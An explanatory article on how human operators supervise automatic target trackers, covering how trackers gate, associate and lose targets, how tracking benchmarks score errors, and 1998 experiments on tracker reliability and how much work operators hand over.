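# Supervising an Automatic Target Tracker: How People Detect Its Errors and What Shapes Their Attention

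## From tracking targets to supervising a tracker

An automatic tracker is software that follows moving objects on a radar, sonar or video display. It records where each object has been and updates that record when the sensor delivers new data. Every tracker makes mistakes, so a person watches the results, corrects the errors and looks for objects the software has missed. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examines how well people do this job.

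An operator on a ship might be watching a display with the ship at its centre and eight other vessels around it. Every 40 seconds, the sensor reports new positions, most of them from the eight vessels and some from false detections. The tracker then moves each vessel's marker to its new position. Two of the vessels are on converging courses and will cross within an update or two. When their reported positions are close together, the tracker may move each marker to the other vessel's position. The display would then show two tidy trails, each connecting one vessel's past positions to the other's current position.

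The eight vessels, the 40-second interval and the stray reports come from a simulation that McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula used at a Canadian defence laboratory and described in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (1998). They chose the vessels' paths to keep near-collisions few. The watch illustrates most of the subject's terms. A target is a real moving object that the operator must keep track of, and here there are eight. A signal is one sensor report of a position, which can come from a target or from noise. In the simulation, each signal was a line in a table giving a bearing, a distance and a strength between 1 and 100. Noise never exceeded a strength of 20 and vanished after an update or two, but some real targets also dropped below 20 for a while, so the operator could not tell from a single faint line whether a ship was there.

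A track is the displayed record of one target's successive positions. The simulation drew the last five positions, with a short line showing course and speed. Association means matching a new signal to an existing track, and this step may go wrong at the crossing. The raw scene is the sensor data or video before the tracker has interpreted it, and the tracker output is the markers, trails, boxes and labels that the software adds.

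### Why navies automated tracking

As late as 1981, operators on most American warships tracked aircraft much as their predecessors had in the 1940s. After spotting a likely echo on a round radar screen, the operator looked near its last position each time the beam came round, found the echo a little further on and marked it. Bath describes in *Terrier/Tartar* how much judgement this took. Operators compared successive echoes with the patterns real aircraft make and built a mental map of the clutter, the unwanted echoes from land, sea and weather.

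They could do this for only a few aircraft at once. In *Search Radar Automation*, Emch and Kirkland report tests from the 1960s in which an operator could accurately track at most six aircraft, in clear conditions, with a beam that came round every eight to ten seconds. Clutter reduced the number drastically. The navy at first added people, so that a senior operator searched for new targets and handed each one to an assistant. This became impractical as tight budgets reduced crews and even small ships had to track many targets.

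Many officers nonetheless believed that their operators were following everything of interest. A team from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory checked by recording both the radar video and the operators' tracks aboard the USS *Mahan* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Slow replay of the video showed many clear aircraft paths, and the operators' tracks matched them very poorly. Crossing paths and fading echoes had confused the operators, who had also missed many aircraft near clutter. An experimental automatic system, working from the same recordings, found and held the great majority. The laboratory was developing that system, and Emch and Kirkland describe the gap in words rather than counts, so its size is hard to judge. Crossing paths were evidently a problem for human operators before tracking was automated.

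Trunk, in *Automatic Detection, Tracking, and Sensor Integration*, a chapter on radar engineering, similarly says that operators in general are very accurate but saturate easily and tire quickly. Merchant shipping followed the same reasoning. *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995), issued by the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, aimed to let an observer do as well with several targets as with one plotted by hand. McFadden, in *Lessons Learned from Application of Software Agent and Decision Support Technologies*, a briefing on naval operations rooms, adds that sensors later became more sensitive and sources of information more numerous. Navies were also working closer to the coast, where there are more contacts and more noise, and wanted to do so with fewer operators.

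### How many targets a person can follow unaided

Psychologists have measured a related limit with a task called multiple-object tracking, introduced in *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988). A person sees a set of identical shapes, a few of which flash to mark them as targets. The flashing stops, all the shapes move about for several seconds, and the person then picks out the targets. Many studies have put the limit at about four targets.

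The number of objects people can track depends on how fast the objects move. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, asked observers to turn up the speed of sixteen circles until they could only just follow the marked ones. Adding a second target lowered the top speed by 30%, and each additional target lowered it further. Observers could follow eight circles at slow speeds but only one at some faster speeds. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, had 17 people follow four discs among eight for four seconds. They identified all four on 97% of trials at the slowest speed and on 82% at the fastest. Four is therefore a fair rule of thumb for a moderately fast and uncrowded display.

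Kamkar, Ghezloo and colleagues (2020) conclude from the experiments they review in *Multiple-target tracking in human and machine vision* that people also find it easier to track objects' positions than to remember which object is which. Remembering which is which matters a good deal for a naval operator. If a warship and a fishing boat exchange labels when their paths cross, every position on the display may still be right even though the labels are wrong.

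The psychologists' figure of four and the radar engineers' figure of six measure different things. The laboratory task lasts seconds and leaves no marks on the screen, whereas a radar operator can return to plotted trails and has several seconds between looks. In the Canadian simulation, working time largely set the limit. In pilot tests, most trained people could update about eight targets by hand in 40 seconds when the table held no noise, and about six when it held an average of six noise signals. In the main experiment, with a tracker that could not follow moving targets, people handled about 5.3 of the eight.

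*Preliminary Studies of Detection Time and Other Factors Involved in AEW Performance* (Lefford and Taubman, 1950) shows how this workload affects the search for new targets. Four naval officers worked in a mock-up of a radar aircraft. Each worked through four versions of a thirty-minute problem in which fifteen simulated targets entered the screen one after another. The officers were to call out each new target at once and otherwise to report the range, bearing, course and speed of all targets as often as they could.

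With an empty scope, an officer took 6 seconds on average to report a new target, less than one ten-second sweep of the beam. The average rose to about 8 seconds with four targets already present and to 81 seconds with 14. Past ten targets, the officers began to number new arrivals in the wrong order and to confuse one with another. Their estimates of range and bearing did not get worse as the screen filled and, if anything, improved slightly. The officers kept making about eleven reports a minute, so they reported each target less often as the number of targets grew.

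The figure of 1.35 minutes is rough. Targets accumulated and never left, so by the time the scope held 14 targets, the officer had been working at it for twenty minutes. The four versions were one problem rotated in 90-degree steps, so the fifteenth target was always the same one on the same relative path. The spread of individual times at that load was about as large as the average. But the rise from six seconds to more than a minute is too steep for these flaws to explain, and it is a good argument for automation, because operators have more time to search when software does the routine updating.

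### What the supervisor does

When the tracker takes over the updating, four duties stay with the person.

1. Find targets that the tracker lacks. In the 1998 simulation the software followed only those targets that the person had found and assigned to it, so a ship that nobody noticed had no marker at all.
2. Notice lost targets, which had a track but are no longer being updated. The operator takes the marker back, matches it to the right signal and, if the target still seems worth delegating, assigns it to the tracker again.
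3. Notice wrong associations, such as the exchange at the crossing. Here the operator must also undo the false match before making the correct one.
4. Remove false tracks, which follow noise instead of a target. In later versions of the simulation the software could create these itself, because it added every signal above a set strength.

The display marks some of these errors but not others. In the simulation, a lost target appeared as a white X in a black circle. This is a flagged error, meaning one that the display marks. A marker that had moved to the wrong signal looked exactly like one that had moved to the right signal. This is an unflagged error, which the operator has to discover by comparing the track with the signals or with what the target was doing before.

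Supervising a tracker therefore differs from tracking by hand. According to McFadden, before automation a naval sensor operator searched the incoming data, detected and tracked possible targets, analysed them and passed reports to a track supervisor, who kept the tactical display up to date. With automatic detection and tracking, the sensor operator monitors what the software has found, compares its decisions with the tactical picture, removes false alarms and examines the data only "if necessary". The sensor data window may no longer be the main display. How often the operator opens it will depend on whether the tracker's picture looks plausible and how much work it takes to manage the system. The track supervisor may still see the contacts from individual sensors but no longer has to evaluate them.

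The switch of display matters because a tracker shows only what it has accepted as a target. If the software rejects a ship or never registers it, no marker appears, and the operator can find the ship only in the raw data. McFadden worries that operators will concentrate on what the system has found and neglect what it has missed. Klein Associates, a firm that reviewed the planned Canadian systems and took a deliberately critical line, also predicted that operators who seldom look at raw data would gradually stop learning what targets and non-targets look like in different conditions. They would then have less to compare the picture with when they do look. The firm based this forecast on other military systems and the general literature on automation, not on measurements of people supervising trackers. McFadden grants that operators handling large quantities of data by hand would probably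 miss anomalies too.

### Reliability, trust, complacency and vigilance

Tracker reliability is the share of the targets given to a tracker that it follows correctly. It depends on the targets and the noise as well as on the software. McFadden and colleagues estimated a reliability of 78% for the best tracker in their first experiment, or 85% if they also counted markers that were following the wrong target. The tracker seems 85% reliable to an operator who never notices when markers exchange targets.

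Trust is the operator's expectation that the tracker will do its job. This expectation can be higher or lower than the tracker's actual reliability. Studies of other automatic controllers have found that people use a controller more when they trust it more.

Complacency means checking automation less often than its failure rate and the consequences of failure justify. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on many kinds of automation, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A missed error does not prove complacency, because an operator may check often enough and still not see the error. Whether complacency explains missed tracker errors is disputed.

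A vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare events as a watch goes on. McFadden distinguishes this decrement, which develops within a single watch and occurs in many monitoring tasks, from complacency, which usually requires several tasks at once and tends to grow from one session to the next.

Much of the evidence on all four comes from cockpits and process control, where a person can often take over and do the task by hand. In an operations room, the data may arrive too fast for that. In much of this literature, moreover, a "tracking task" is a steering task in which the participant works a control to keep a cursor on a mark. For example, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, switched a tracking sub-task between manual and automated control at fixed intervals while pilots managed fuel and monitored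 systems by hand. Like an autopilot, such automation does not have to work out which signal belongs to which target, so its supervisor has no exchanged tracks to catch.

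## How an automatic tracker works and how it fails

### One update

In the 1998 Canadian simulation, each time a new table of signals arrived, the tracker compared the position of each marker the operator had assigned to it with the position of every signal not yet matched to a target. It gave a score of zero to signals outside an ellipse around the marker, called the gate, and gave each signal inside a probability based on its distance from the marker. The tracker then moved the marker to the signal with the highest probability, if that probability exceeded a minimum called the association threshold. If no signal qualified, the tracker did not update the marker, and the display put an X in it. Unused signals went into the operator's table.

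McFadden and colleagues could change the ellipse's size and the threshold. A larger ellipse makes a marker more likely to get a signal, but also more likely to get the wrong one. A higher threshold has the opposite effects. At every setting, the tracker did worse when the table held more signals and when targets moved fast, zigzagged or circled.

The two controls also caused the tracker to lose targets in different ways. With a small ellipse, it followed some targets consistently and others not at all. With a high threshold, it was more erratic and could hold a target on one update and drop it on the next. This may be partly because the threshold was stricter for weak signals than for strong ones, so its strictness changed as a target's signal strength varied.

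### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A target moves 3 units between updates. Stray signals fall at random, with an average density of 0.02 per square unit. This is about the density in the Canadian simulation, which scattered about six noise signals within 10 units of the ship. The gate is a circle around the target's last position, and the tracker takes the nearest signal inside it.

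A gate of radius 2 covers about 12.6 square units and holds 0.25 stray signals on average. The target's new signal is 3 units away, outside the gate, so the tracker loses it. Usually the gate is empty and the display can flag the loss. But 22% of the time the gate contains at least one stray signal, so the marker moves to a stray signal and no flag appears.

A gate of radius 4 is wide enough that the target's signal no longer falls outside it, but it covers about 50 square units, so on average it also contains one stray signal. The tracker picks the signal nearest the target's old position, so it follows a stray whenever one lies less than 3 units from that position. This has a 43% chance of happening on each update.

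No intermediate radius solves the problem, because a gate that reaches 3 units also admits everything closer. A distance threshold doesn't solve it either, because it acts as a smaller gate.

### Predicting the next position

Radar trackers avoid much of this error by moving the gate to where the target should be next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual method. The simplest motion model assumes constant velocity, so the predicted position is the last position plus velocity times elapsed time. A Kalman filter, a standard procedure for combining predictions with noisy measurements, makes this prediction and estimates how far off it is likely to be.

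The gate then depends on that estimate. For a signal at position z and a predicted signal at ẑ, the tracker calculates

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

where S is a matrix describing the expected spread of signals around the prediction. A miss of one unit counts for less in a direction where the prediction is poor. The tracker accepts a signal as a candidate if d² is below a limit. In two dimensions a limit of 9.21 admits 99% of the target's true signals, if the motion model is right. The gate is an ellipse with an area of π times the limit times the square root of the determinant of S, a formula given in *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018).

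Suppose the target in the example holds a straight course and prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 units in each direction. The 99% gate is now a circle of radius 1.5 units around the predicted position. It contains an average of 0.14 stray signals, and the marker goes to a stray on only about 3% of updates.

But if the target turns by more than about 30 degrees between two updates, its signal falls outside this gate. A gate wide enough to catch a right-angle turn has a radius of 4.2 and holds 1.1 stray signals, slightly more than the crude gate of radius 4. Pulford, in *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015), calls widening the gate for a manoeuvre risky when there is clutter. A false signal off to one side can look like the start of a turn, so following manoeuvres conflicts with rejecting noise.

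When the gates of two tracks overlap, the tracker must also assign signals to tracks. The common method gives each track at most one signal and picks the set of pairings with the best overall fit. It is fast, but it keeps only one set even when another fits almost as well. Probabilistic data association instead moves each track to a weighted average of the signals in its gate and increases the stated uncertainty when those signals are far apart. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible histories and discards the unlikely ones as more signals arrive. Both methods handle crossing tracks better but need more computation, and multiple-hypothesis tracking may change an assignment after the operator has seen it.

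### What each failure looks like to the operator

In the 1998 simulation, an X meant that no signal had passed the tracker's test. The software had no further test to detect a wrong signal that had passed. This limit largely determines which errors a display can flag.

A tracker loses a target when the target's signal falls outside the gate, scores below the threshold or never arrives. The simulation flagged lost targets immediately. Many other trackers let the marker coast, or continue along its predicted course while the uncertainty grows, and delete the track after a set time without a signal. Coasting bridges short gaps in the signal, but unless the display draws coasting markers differently, the operator sees the marker follow a plausible course with no target beneath it and then vanish. If the target reappears later, it may get a new track and number, and the operator has to work out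 that it is an old contact.

A misassociation at a crossing is harder to see. McFadden and colleagues found that most misassociations arose when two targets passed close to each other, and that these often left a strange deviation in the trail. The five-position trail covered only about three minutes, so this clue soon disappeared. Both markers then sat on real targets, moved at believable speeds, received every update and carried no flag. In the first experiment, people could also check a feedback window that graphed the tracker's score over the last ten updates. A swap lowered that score, but the graph did not show which markers were wrong.

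The simulation could calculate that score because it had every target's true position. A working tracker has to rely on internal checks, whose results may look better than they should. Engineers often judge a Kalman filter by how far, on average, accepted signals fall from its predictions. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this average is too low even when every signal is genuine, because the gate has already removed the largest misses. For a 99% gate in two dimensions, the paper's formula puts the average only about 5% too low, but taking the nearest of several candidates lowers it further. The check also reveals little after a swap, because once the filter has adjusted to the other target's course, that target's signals fall close to the predictions too.

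A marker can also drift onto noise, clutter or a patch of background. One wrong signal shifts the prediction, so the next gate is in the wrong place and may exclude the real target. Pulford notes that trackers that take the nearest signal often stray from the target in clutter. The operator sees an ordinary marker that wanders or stops on an echo from land, and no flag appears while signals keep arriving. In the Canadian simulation, noise was so short-lived that a marker which had jumped to it would often run out of signals and get its X, but by then the target could be some distance away. The error is easier to see on a video display, where the box surrounds empty background, but only if the operator is looking at the picture inside the box.

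When the tracker misses a target, the display has no marker for the operator to flag. The target's signals may be too weak, too close to clutter or too irregular to meet the tracker's rule for starting a track. A typical rule requires a set number of detections within the last few updates. If the rule requires three detections in a row and updates come every 40 seconds, a ship's marker appears at least 80 seconds after its first detection.

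Relaxing that rule produces more false tracks. A false track usually looks like a real one, although it may be short-lived or follow an unlikely course. *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020), a paper on scoring trackers, argues that surveillance systems should prioritize finding every object because human observers can easily ignore extra detections. The paper does not test this claim, which is less convincing when there are dozens of extra tracks and an operator has to check each one.

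### What appearance adds

Radar trackers rely mainly on position and motion, but a video tracker can also use what each target looks like. In most current systems, a detector draws a box around every object in a frame. A neural network then converts the image in each box into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that similar-looking objects get similar lists. The tracker scores each possible pairing of a box with a track by how far the box is from the track's predicted position and how much its embedding differs from the one stored for the track. If two pedestrians cross, their positions may be of little use in telling them apart, but the tracker can still distinguish them if one wears a red coat and the other a grey one.

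Appearance is least useful when people overlap, because one person's box contains part of the other. If the tracker updates its stored description of a person then, the description mixes the two people. *FC-Track* (Ju, Zhao and Namiki, 2026) stops the updates once another box covers 30% of a person's box. After a heavy overlap, it compares the next detection with both people's stored descriptions and reassigns it if the other person is a clearly better match.

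Other recent trackers measure how close the decision was. *ARC-SORT* (Adari, 2026) calculates how much the total matching score would fall if two tracks exchanged signals. If the score would barely fall, the tracker saves both earlier descriptions, collects evidence from later frames and makes at most one corrective exchange. It made 95 such corrections on 150 test videos of team sports. A check on separate videos confirmed 11 corrections as right and none as wrong.

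*Selective Mask Propagation for Multi-Object Tracking* (Holmberg, 2026) uses a similar warning to activate a more powerful model, which follows a person's outline pixel by pixel. On dance videos, the warning opened 1,374 short windows, and the second model changed an identity in 141 of them. Outlines can also fail by drifting, shrinking to a fragment, or converging until two cover the same person.

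Both systems use the near-tie internally but do not show it to anyone. When targets cross, however, it is one of the few available signs that a healthy-looking track may be wrong.

### How benchmarks count the errors

Researchers test video trackers on recordings in which people have marked the true position and identity of every object. An identity switch occurs when the tracker correctly detects an object but gives it a different track number than at its previous detection. This covers two of the failures above, a swap between targets and a lost target that returns under a new number.

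An older measure, MOTA (multiple object tracking accuracy), adds up the errors:

MOTA = 1 − (missed detections + false detections + identity switches) / true detections

IDF1 pairs each true path with at most one track and scores how much of the two agree. HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), which Luiten and colleagues introduced, combines detection with identity over the whole recording. At a given standard of positional accuracy, it is

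HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones. For each correct detection, AssA measures how well its track matches its target across all frames, by dividing the number of detections that share both that track and that target by the number that share either. The published HOTA score is an average over 19 thresholds of positional accuracy.

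The same error can score very differently depending on the measure. If a tracker perfectly detects two targets for 100 frames each, but swaps their identity numbers halfway through and never swaps them back, it makes two identity switches in 200 true detections, so MOTA is 99%. IDF1 is 50%, because each track matches its target for only half the frames. For HOTA, each detection shares both its track and its target with 50 detections (including itself), only its target with another 50, and only its track with another 50. AssA is then 50/150, or one third, and HOTA is 58%.

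MOTA is high because it compares each detection only with the previous one, so it counts the exchange of labels once, however long the wrong labels last. An operator who watches for smooth movement and regular updates would also think the tracker was working well.

Counts of identity switches can also be misleading. Adari's corrections raised the number of switches on the test videos from 1,238 to 1,414, because each repair changes two labels, yet HOTA rose by one point. Ju and colleagues stress how long an error lasts. They report that under 30% of their tracker's identity switches were long-term, a much lower share than in existing live trackers, although its overall HOTA on street scenes rose by only 0.01 points.

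### Current results and remaining weaknesses

Scores vary more between scenes than between good trackers. The table gives strong results from late 2025 and 2026. The figures for football and tiny objects are from *Training-Free Long-Term Multi-Object Tracking for Sports Video Analytics* (2026) and *GateMOT* (2026), respectively. The dance result is from *Learning Association via Track-Detection Matching for Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), as Adari lists it. All the scores are for software running without human supervision.

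| Benchmark | Scene | HOTA | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoccerNet-tracking | Football | 88.6 | *Training-Free Long-Term Multi-Object Tracking for Sports Video Analytics* |
| SportsMOT | Basketball, volleyball and football | 87.2 | Holmberg |
| DanceTrack | Group dancing | 70.1 | Adari |
| MOT17 | Pedestrians in streets | 67.0 | Ju and colleagues |
| MOT20 | Dense crowds | 65.7 | Ju and colleagues |
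| BEE24 | Tiny, crowded, similar-looking objects | 48.4 | *GateMOT* |

Trackers have improved a lot on sports video. ByteTrack, an earlier tracker that relies on motion and overlap, scores 64.1 on SportsMOT, 23 points below Holmberg's system. Their MOTA scores are much closer, at 95.9 for ByteTrack and 98.1 for the newer system. Both find nearly all the players, and the gain comes mostly from keeping each player's identity consistent.

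However, the two highest scores in the table would overstate how well a tracker performs on a live watch, because both systems use later footage to join pieces of track after the software has finished following them. In Holmberg's tests, this step added about 8 points, while the outline-following model added between 1 and 2. The best SportsMOT score that Adari lists for a tracker without such a step is 82.1.

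Joining helps so much because targets that leave the picture cause a large share of the errors. In Adari's football videos, 64% of identity switches followed a gap of more than 20 frames. Nearly all of those gaps occurred because the player had left the camera's view, typically for 111 frames. A motion prediction is useless after so long, especially if the camera has moved. When Adari stopped using predicted motion to reject links across long gaps, HOTA on the trial videos rose from 79 to 84.

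Long concealment has the same effect when the target stays within the camera's view. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes vehicles filmed from drones. Four kept their numbers after a tree, a van, a traffic-light board or a toll-station roof hid them, but a fifth, hidden for 50 frames, came back with a new number. Trackers without appearance information also treated vehicles emerging from under a bridge as new, because the vehicles reappeared too far from their predicted positions. *SAMOFT* (2026), which adds pixel-level motion to the usual cues, lists long, complete concealment as an open problem. In one of its examples, a dance scene, heavy overlap caused a chain of identity switches in the tracker that SAMOFT improves on.

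Camera movement makes these problems worse. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026), a benchmark of drone footage, reports that current trackers fail mainly because they do not recognise targets after long concealment and because they split one target into several tracks when the viewpoint changes sharply. Trackers did worst in two scenes, an overpass and a campus entrance, which combined complex camera motion with small objects and persistent concealment.

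A strict gate still fails when targets move unpredictably. Adari tried the statistical gate used in radar on team sports, at a setting meant to admit 95% of true matches. HOTA fell from 77.0 to 71.3 and identity switches doubled, because athletes stop, turn and collide in ways that the motion model does not predict. Loosening the gate recovered most of the loss but never all of it. Adari's tracker instead widens the area in which it compares boxes whenever its prediction is uncertain. This scored 78.0, against 77.0 for the one fixed width in the same comparison. The tracker can use a wider area partly because appearance helps it sort through the extra candidates.

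A radar or sonar tracker has less information to work with than a video tracker. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, tracking with radar relies mainly on motion and geometry, and less on appearance. The recent gains in video tracking may therefore carry over only partly to a naval display, which represents a ship by its bearing, distance and signal strength, and where the next report may not arrive for 40 seconds.

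## Tracker reliability and how much tracking people hand over

A tracker that loses a fifth of its targets can still save an operator a lot of work, if the operator uses it and corrects the ones it loses. Research on other automatic controllers suggested that people would make little use of a tracker unless it was very reliable. In their 1998 experiments, McFadden and colleagues tested this by varying the tracker's reliability and letting people decide how many targets to give it.

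### Assigning targets and taking them back

The tracking display filled the left half of the screen. White circles marked the targets that the person was updating by hand, and black circles marked the tracker's. To the right were a column of buttons and two tables of signals, only one of which the person could see at a time. The manual table listed the signals that the tracker had not used, and the tracker's table listed those it had matched to its own markers.

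Each run began with an empty display. To start a track, the person chose a signal from the manual table and pressed "Add". Pressing "Assign" then turned the marker black and moved its signal to the tracker's table. When new signals arrived, an X appeared in every marker. The tracker cleared the X from each marker it could match, and the person handled the markers that still had one.

Updating a white marker took three clicks: on the marker, the new signal and "Associate". Repairing a lost target and returning it to the tracker took seven clicks. Repairing a misassociation took even more, and a swap left two markers to repair.

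The feedback window showed a score from 0 to 100, based on the share of targets updated correctly and the share of noise signals added by mistake. It normally showed the person's own score, and showed the tracker's only while the tracker's table was open. Someone who stayed with the manual table, which held all the unfinished work, would therefore not see the tracker's score fall.

### Experiment 1: four levels of reliability

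Eight people took part, five of them military personnel. They trained for at least four sessions, starting with four targets and working up to eight. Each then completed fifteen 20-minute test runs with up to eight targets, combining three scenarios with five conditions. In three conditions the tracker had a small, medium or large gate. In the other two the gate was too small for the tracker to follow any moving target, which made it useless. One of these two was the baseline. New signals arrived every 40 seconds in every condition except the second of these, where they arrived every 50 seconds.

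The experimenters told people to use the tracker as much or as little as they wished. People knew that it was sometimes very reliable and sometimes no help at all, but not how good it would be on a given run.

McFadden and colleagues had to estimate the tracker's reliability because nobody gave it all eight targets on every update. They plotted the percentage of assigned targets that the tracker followed correctly against the number assigned, fitted a straight line, and read off the value for eight targets, which was 53%, 70% and 78% for the three gates. These figures would differ in other scenarios or with other amounts of noise.

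With the useless tracker, people kept 66% of the targets correctly updated. As reliability rose, person and tracker together kept 80%, 89% and then 92% correctly updated. Even the tracker that failed on almost half its targets made up a good part of the shortfall from 100%. The last gain, from 89% to 92%, was not statistically significant.

The better trackers also left people with more free time. On average, people took their last action 35 seconds into the 40-second update when the tracker was useless, and less than 20 seconds into it when the tracker was at its best. That left more than 20 seconds in which they could have checked the tracker's work or searched for faint targets.

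Extra time without a working tracker helped much less. At their usual pace, people should have handled at least one more target in the 50-second condition, but they handled only 0.3 more. They also mistook more noise signals for targets. McFadden and colleagues suggest that people dealt with the strong signals first and spent the added time on faint ones they could not tell from noise. The longer interval also let each target move further between updates, which made it harder to match to its previous position.

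### The errors that remained

Lost and missed targets both became less common as the tracker improved. With fewer markers to update by hand, people had time to repair lost targets and look for new ones. Even with the best tracker, people still missed some targets because they had to find faint new ones themselves.

Because noise was so short-lived, people could have used the tracker to test these faint signals by adding every doubtful one, assigning them all to the tracker, and removing those it failed to follow on the next update. This would have created many short-lived false alarms. There were fairly few, so McFadden and colleagues concluded that hardly anyone used this method.

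Misassociations did not fall significantly as the tracker improved. Better trackers made more of them, while people, who did less of the matching, made fewer. The total also depended on how much each person used the tracker. Four of the eight participants assigned it fewer targets than it could have followed at its current reliability, and the other four assigned it more. The light users assigned it most of their targets at the start of a run and then cut back, while the heavy users assigned targets at much the same rate throughout.

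The table gives misassociations as percentages of targets. One of the three scenarios contained the clearest cases of targets passing close together, and its figures appear separately.

| Scenario | Participants | Error made by | Useless tracker | 53% reliable | 70% reliable | 78% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Heavy users | Person | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All three | Heavy users | Tracker | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
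| All three | Light users | Person | 5.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| All three | Light users | Tracker | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Crossing paths | Heavy users | Person | 2.9 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Crossing paths | Heavy users | Tracker | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Crossing paths | Light users | Person | 6.0 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Crossing paths | Light users | Tracker | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Across all scenarios, the person's and the tracker's errors together totaled 4.8% for heavy users with the useless tracker and 4.5% with the best one, while the light users' total fell from 5.7% to 1.8%. In the crossing scenario, the heavy users' total rose from 2.9% to 11.5%, while the light users' fell from 6.0% to 3.1%. With a better tracker, then, heavy users had fewer lost targets but more wrong matches where paths crossed.

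This comparison is suggestive at best. McFadden and colleagues formed the groups after seeing how people behaved, each group had only four members, and the difference in misassociations between them was not statistically significant. Heavy users also gave the tracker more targets, so it had more opportunities to make mistakes. That alone probably does not explain the gap between 10.9% and 2.3%, since light users also began each run by assigning most of their targets.

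The 10.9% error figure reflects how long errors lasted as well as how many occurred. If two markers exchanged targets and nobody corrected them, the researchers counted another pair of errors at every later update. A 20-minute run has 30 updates and at most 240 target positions, so 10.9% is at most about 26 positions. A single swap left uncorrected for 13 updates, or just under nine minutes, would produce that many. Some errors may also have begun with the person. If someone confused two targets and then assigned both to the tracker, the researchers counted the mix-up as tracker error from then on.

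McFadden and colleagues attribute the uncorrected errors to inadequate monitoring of a tracker that seemed reliable. People usually had time to correct these errors.

### How good should the team have been?

A simple benchmark helps in judging the joint scores. Suppose that the person and the tracker both attempt every target, that their failures are independent, and that a target goes untracked only when both fail. If h is the person's success rate without help and a is the tracker's reliability, the expected joint success rate is

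1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

With h at 66% and a at 53%, the chance that both fail is 0.34 × 0.47, or 16%, so the benchmark is 84%. The benchmarks for the two better trackers are 90% and 93%. The teams scored 80%, 89% and 92%, which is four percentage points below the benchmark with the weakest tracker and about one point below with the others.

This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the 1998 paper. Its assumption of independence is doubtful. The person and the tracker worked from the same signals, and a weak or noisy signal was hard for both. The tracker could not attempt a target the person had missed. The display gave no warning after a misassociation, so the person usually made no second attempt. These factors should push the joint score below the benchmark.

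The tracker also changed h, which pushes the score the other way. The 66% comes from people trying to update all eight targets in 40 seconds and managing about 5.3. A tracker that follows 53% of eight targets handles about 4.2, leaving the person 3.8, fewer than the 5.3 they could manage. If time were the only limit, even this tracker should have brought the team close to 100%. The score probably matched the benchmark closely because these effects partly cancelled out. The match does not show that people used the tracker about as well as possible, especially as they finished each update with time to spare.

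People often do worse than such benchmarks when automation advises them. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, asked people to choose between two answers with the help of an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgements, but the 60% aid did not. Earlier studies of this kind had found that aided people fell well short of the best possible result. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) likewise found that people and their aid together performed most like the least efficient models it tested.

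A 53% tracker may have been useful when a 60% adviser was not because the display marked each target the tracker lost. People supervising the tracker therefore knew which cases needed their attention and could leave the others alone, whereas people with an adviser must decide each time whether to believe it. The display did not mark misassociations, so for those errors the tracker's supervisors were no better informed than people with an adviser.

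### Experiment 2: a tracker that gets better or worse

People may have kept using the poor trackers in the first experiment because eight targets were too many to handle by hand, or because they never knew what to expect. The second experiment examined both possibilities. Twenty people, two of them military, tracked either six or eight targets. Half used a better tracker for two sessions and then a worse one for two, and the other half used them in the opposite order. Each person completed six runs with each tracker.

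McFadden and colleagues kept the gate at the largest size from the first experiment and changed the association threshold instead. For the better tracker, they set it at 0.1 for signals with a strength above 10 and at 0.6 for weaker ones. For the worse tracker, they used 0.6 and 0.9. The results section prints these values at a tenth of their size in one place, apparently by mistake. The estimated reliability was 89% for the better tracker and 60% for the worse one.

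McFadden and colleagues expected people to use the tracker less when it got worse, especially those with only six targets, who could come closer to managing without it. The table averages results over the two orders because order had no significant effect on performance.

| Targets | Tracker reliability | Targets given to tracker | Targets tracked by the team | Missed | Lost | Time of last action |
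|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 87.0% | 94.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 15.5 s |
| 6 | 60% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 5.3% | 3.1% | 24.9 s |
| 8 | 89% | 96.4% | 91.8% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 12.2 s |
| 8 | 60% | 83.5% | 81.2% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 28.7 s |

Participants used the worse tracker less on average, but the difference was just short of statistical significance and came mostly from a few people. Two participants who had started with the better tracker cut their use by half or more when it deteriorated. A third, who had started with the worse one, increased use by 30% when it improved. The other 17 kept their use fairly steady. Even with six targets, five of the ten participants used both versions as much as they could.

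People's use of the tracker stayed steady, but the way they worked changed. With eight targets, they finished 12 seconds into the update with the better tracker and almost 29 seconds into it with the worse one, as they took back lost targets, repaired them and assigned them again. Missed targets nearly tripled, probably because the repairs took time away from searching. Counting only the targets that operators assigned would leave out most of the effect of the lower reliability.

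People who used the tracker more also tended to have more targets tracked. In the eight-target groups, the correlation was 0.80 with the better tracker and 0.87 with the worse one. Judging by the results section, the count seems to include only targets the tracker was following, which would make some correlation inevitable. Even if the count covered all targets, the cause would be unclear, because using the tracker less may have left people with too much to do, or less skilled people may have had no time to reassign the targets it dropped. In the first experiment, light and heavy users performed about equally well whenever the tracker worked.

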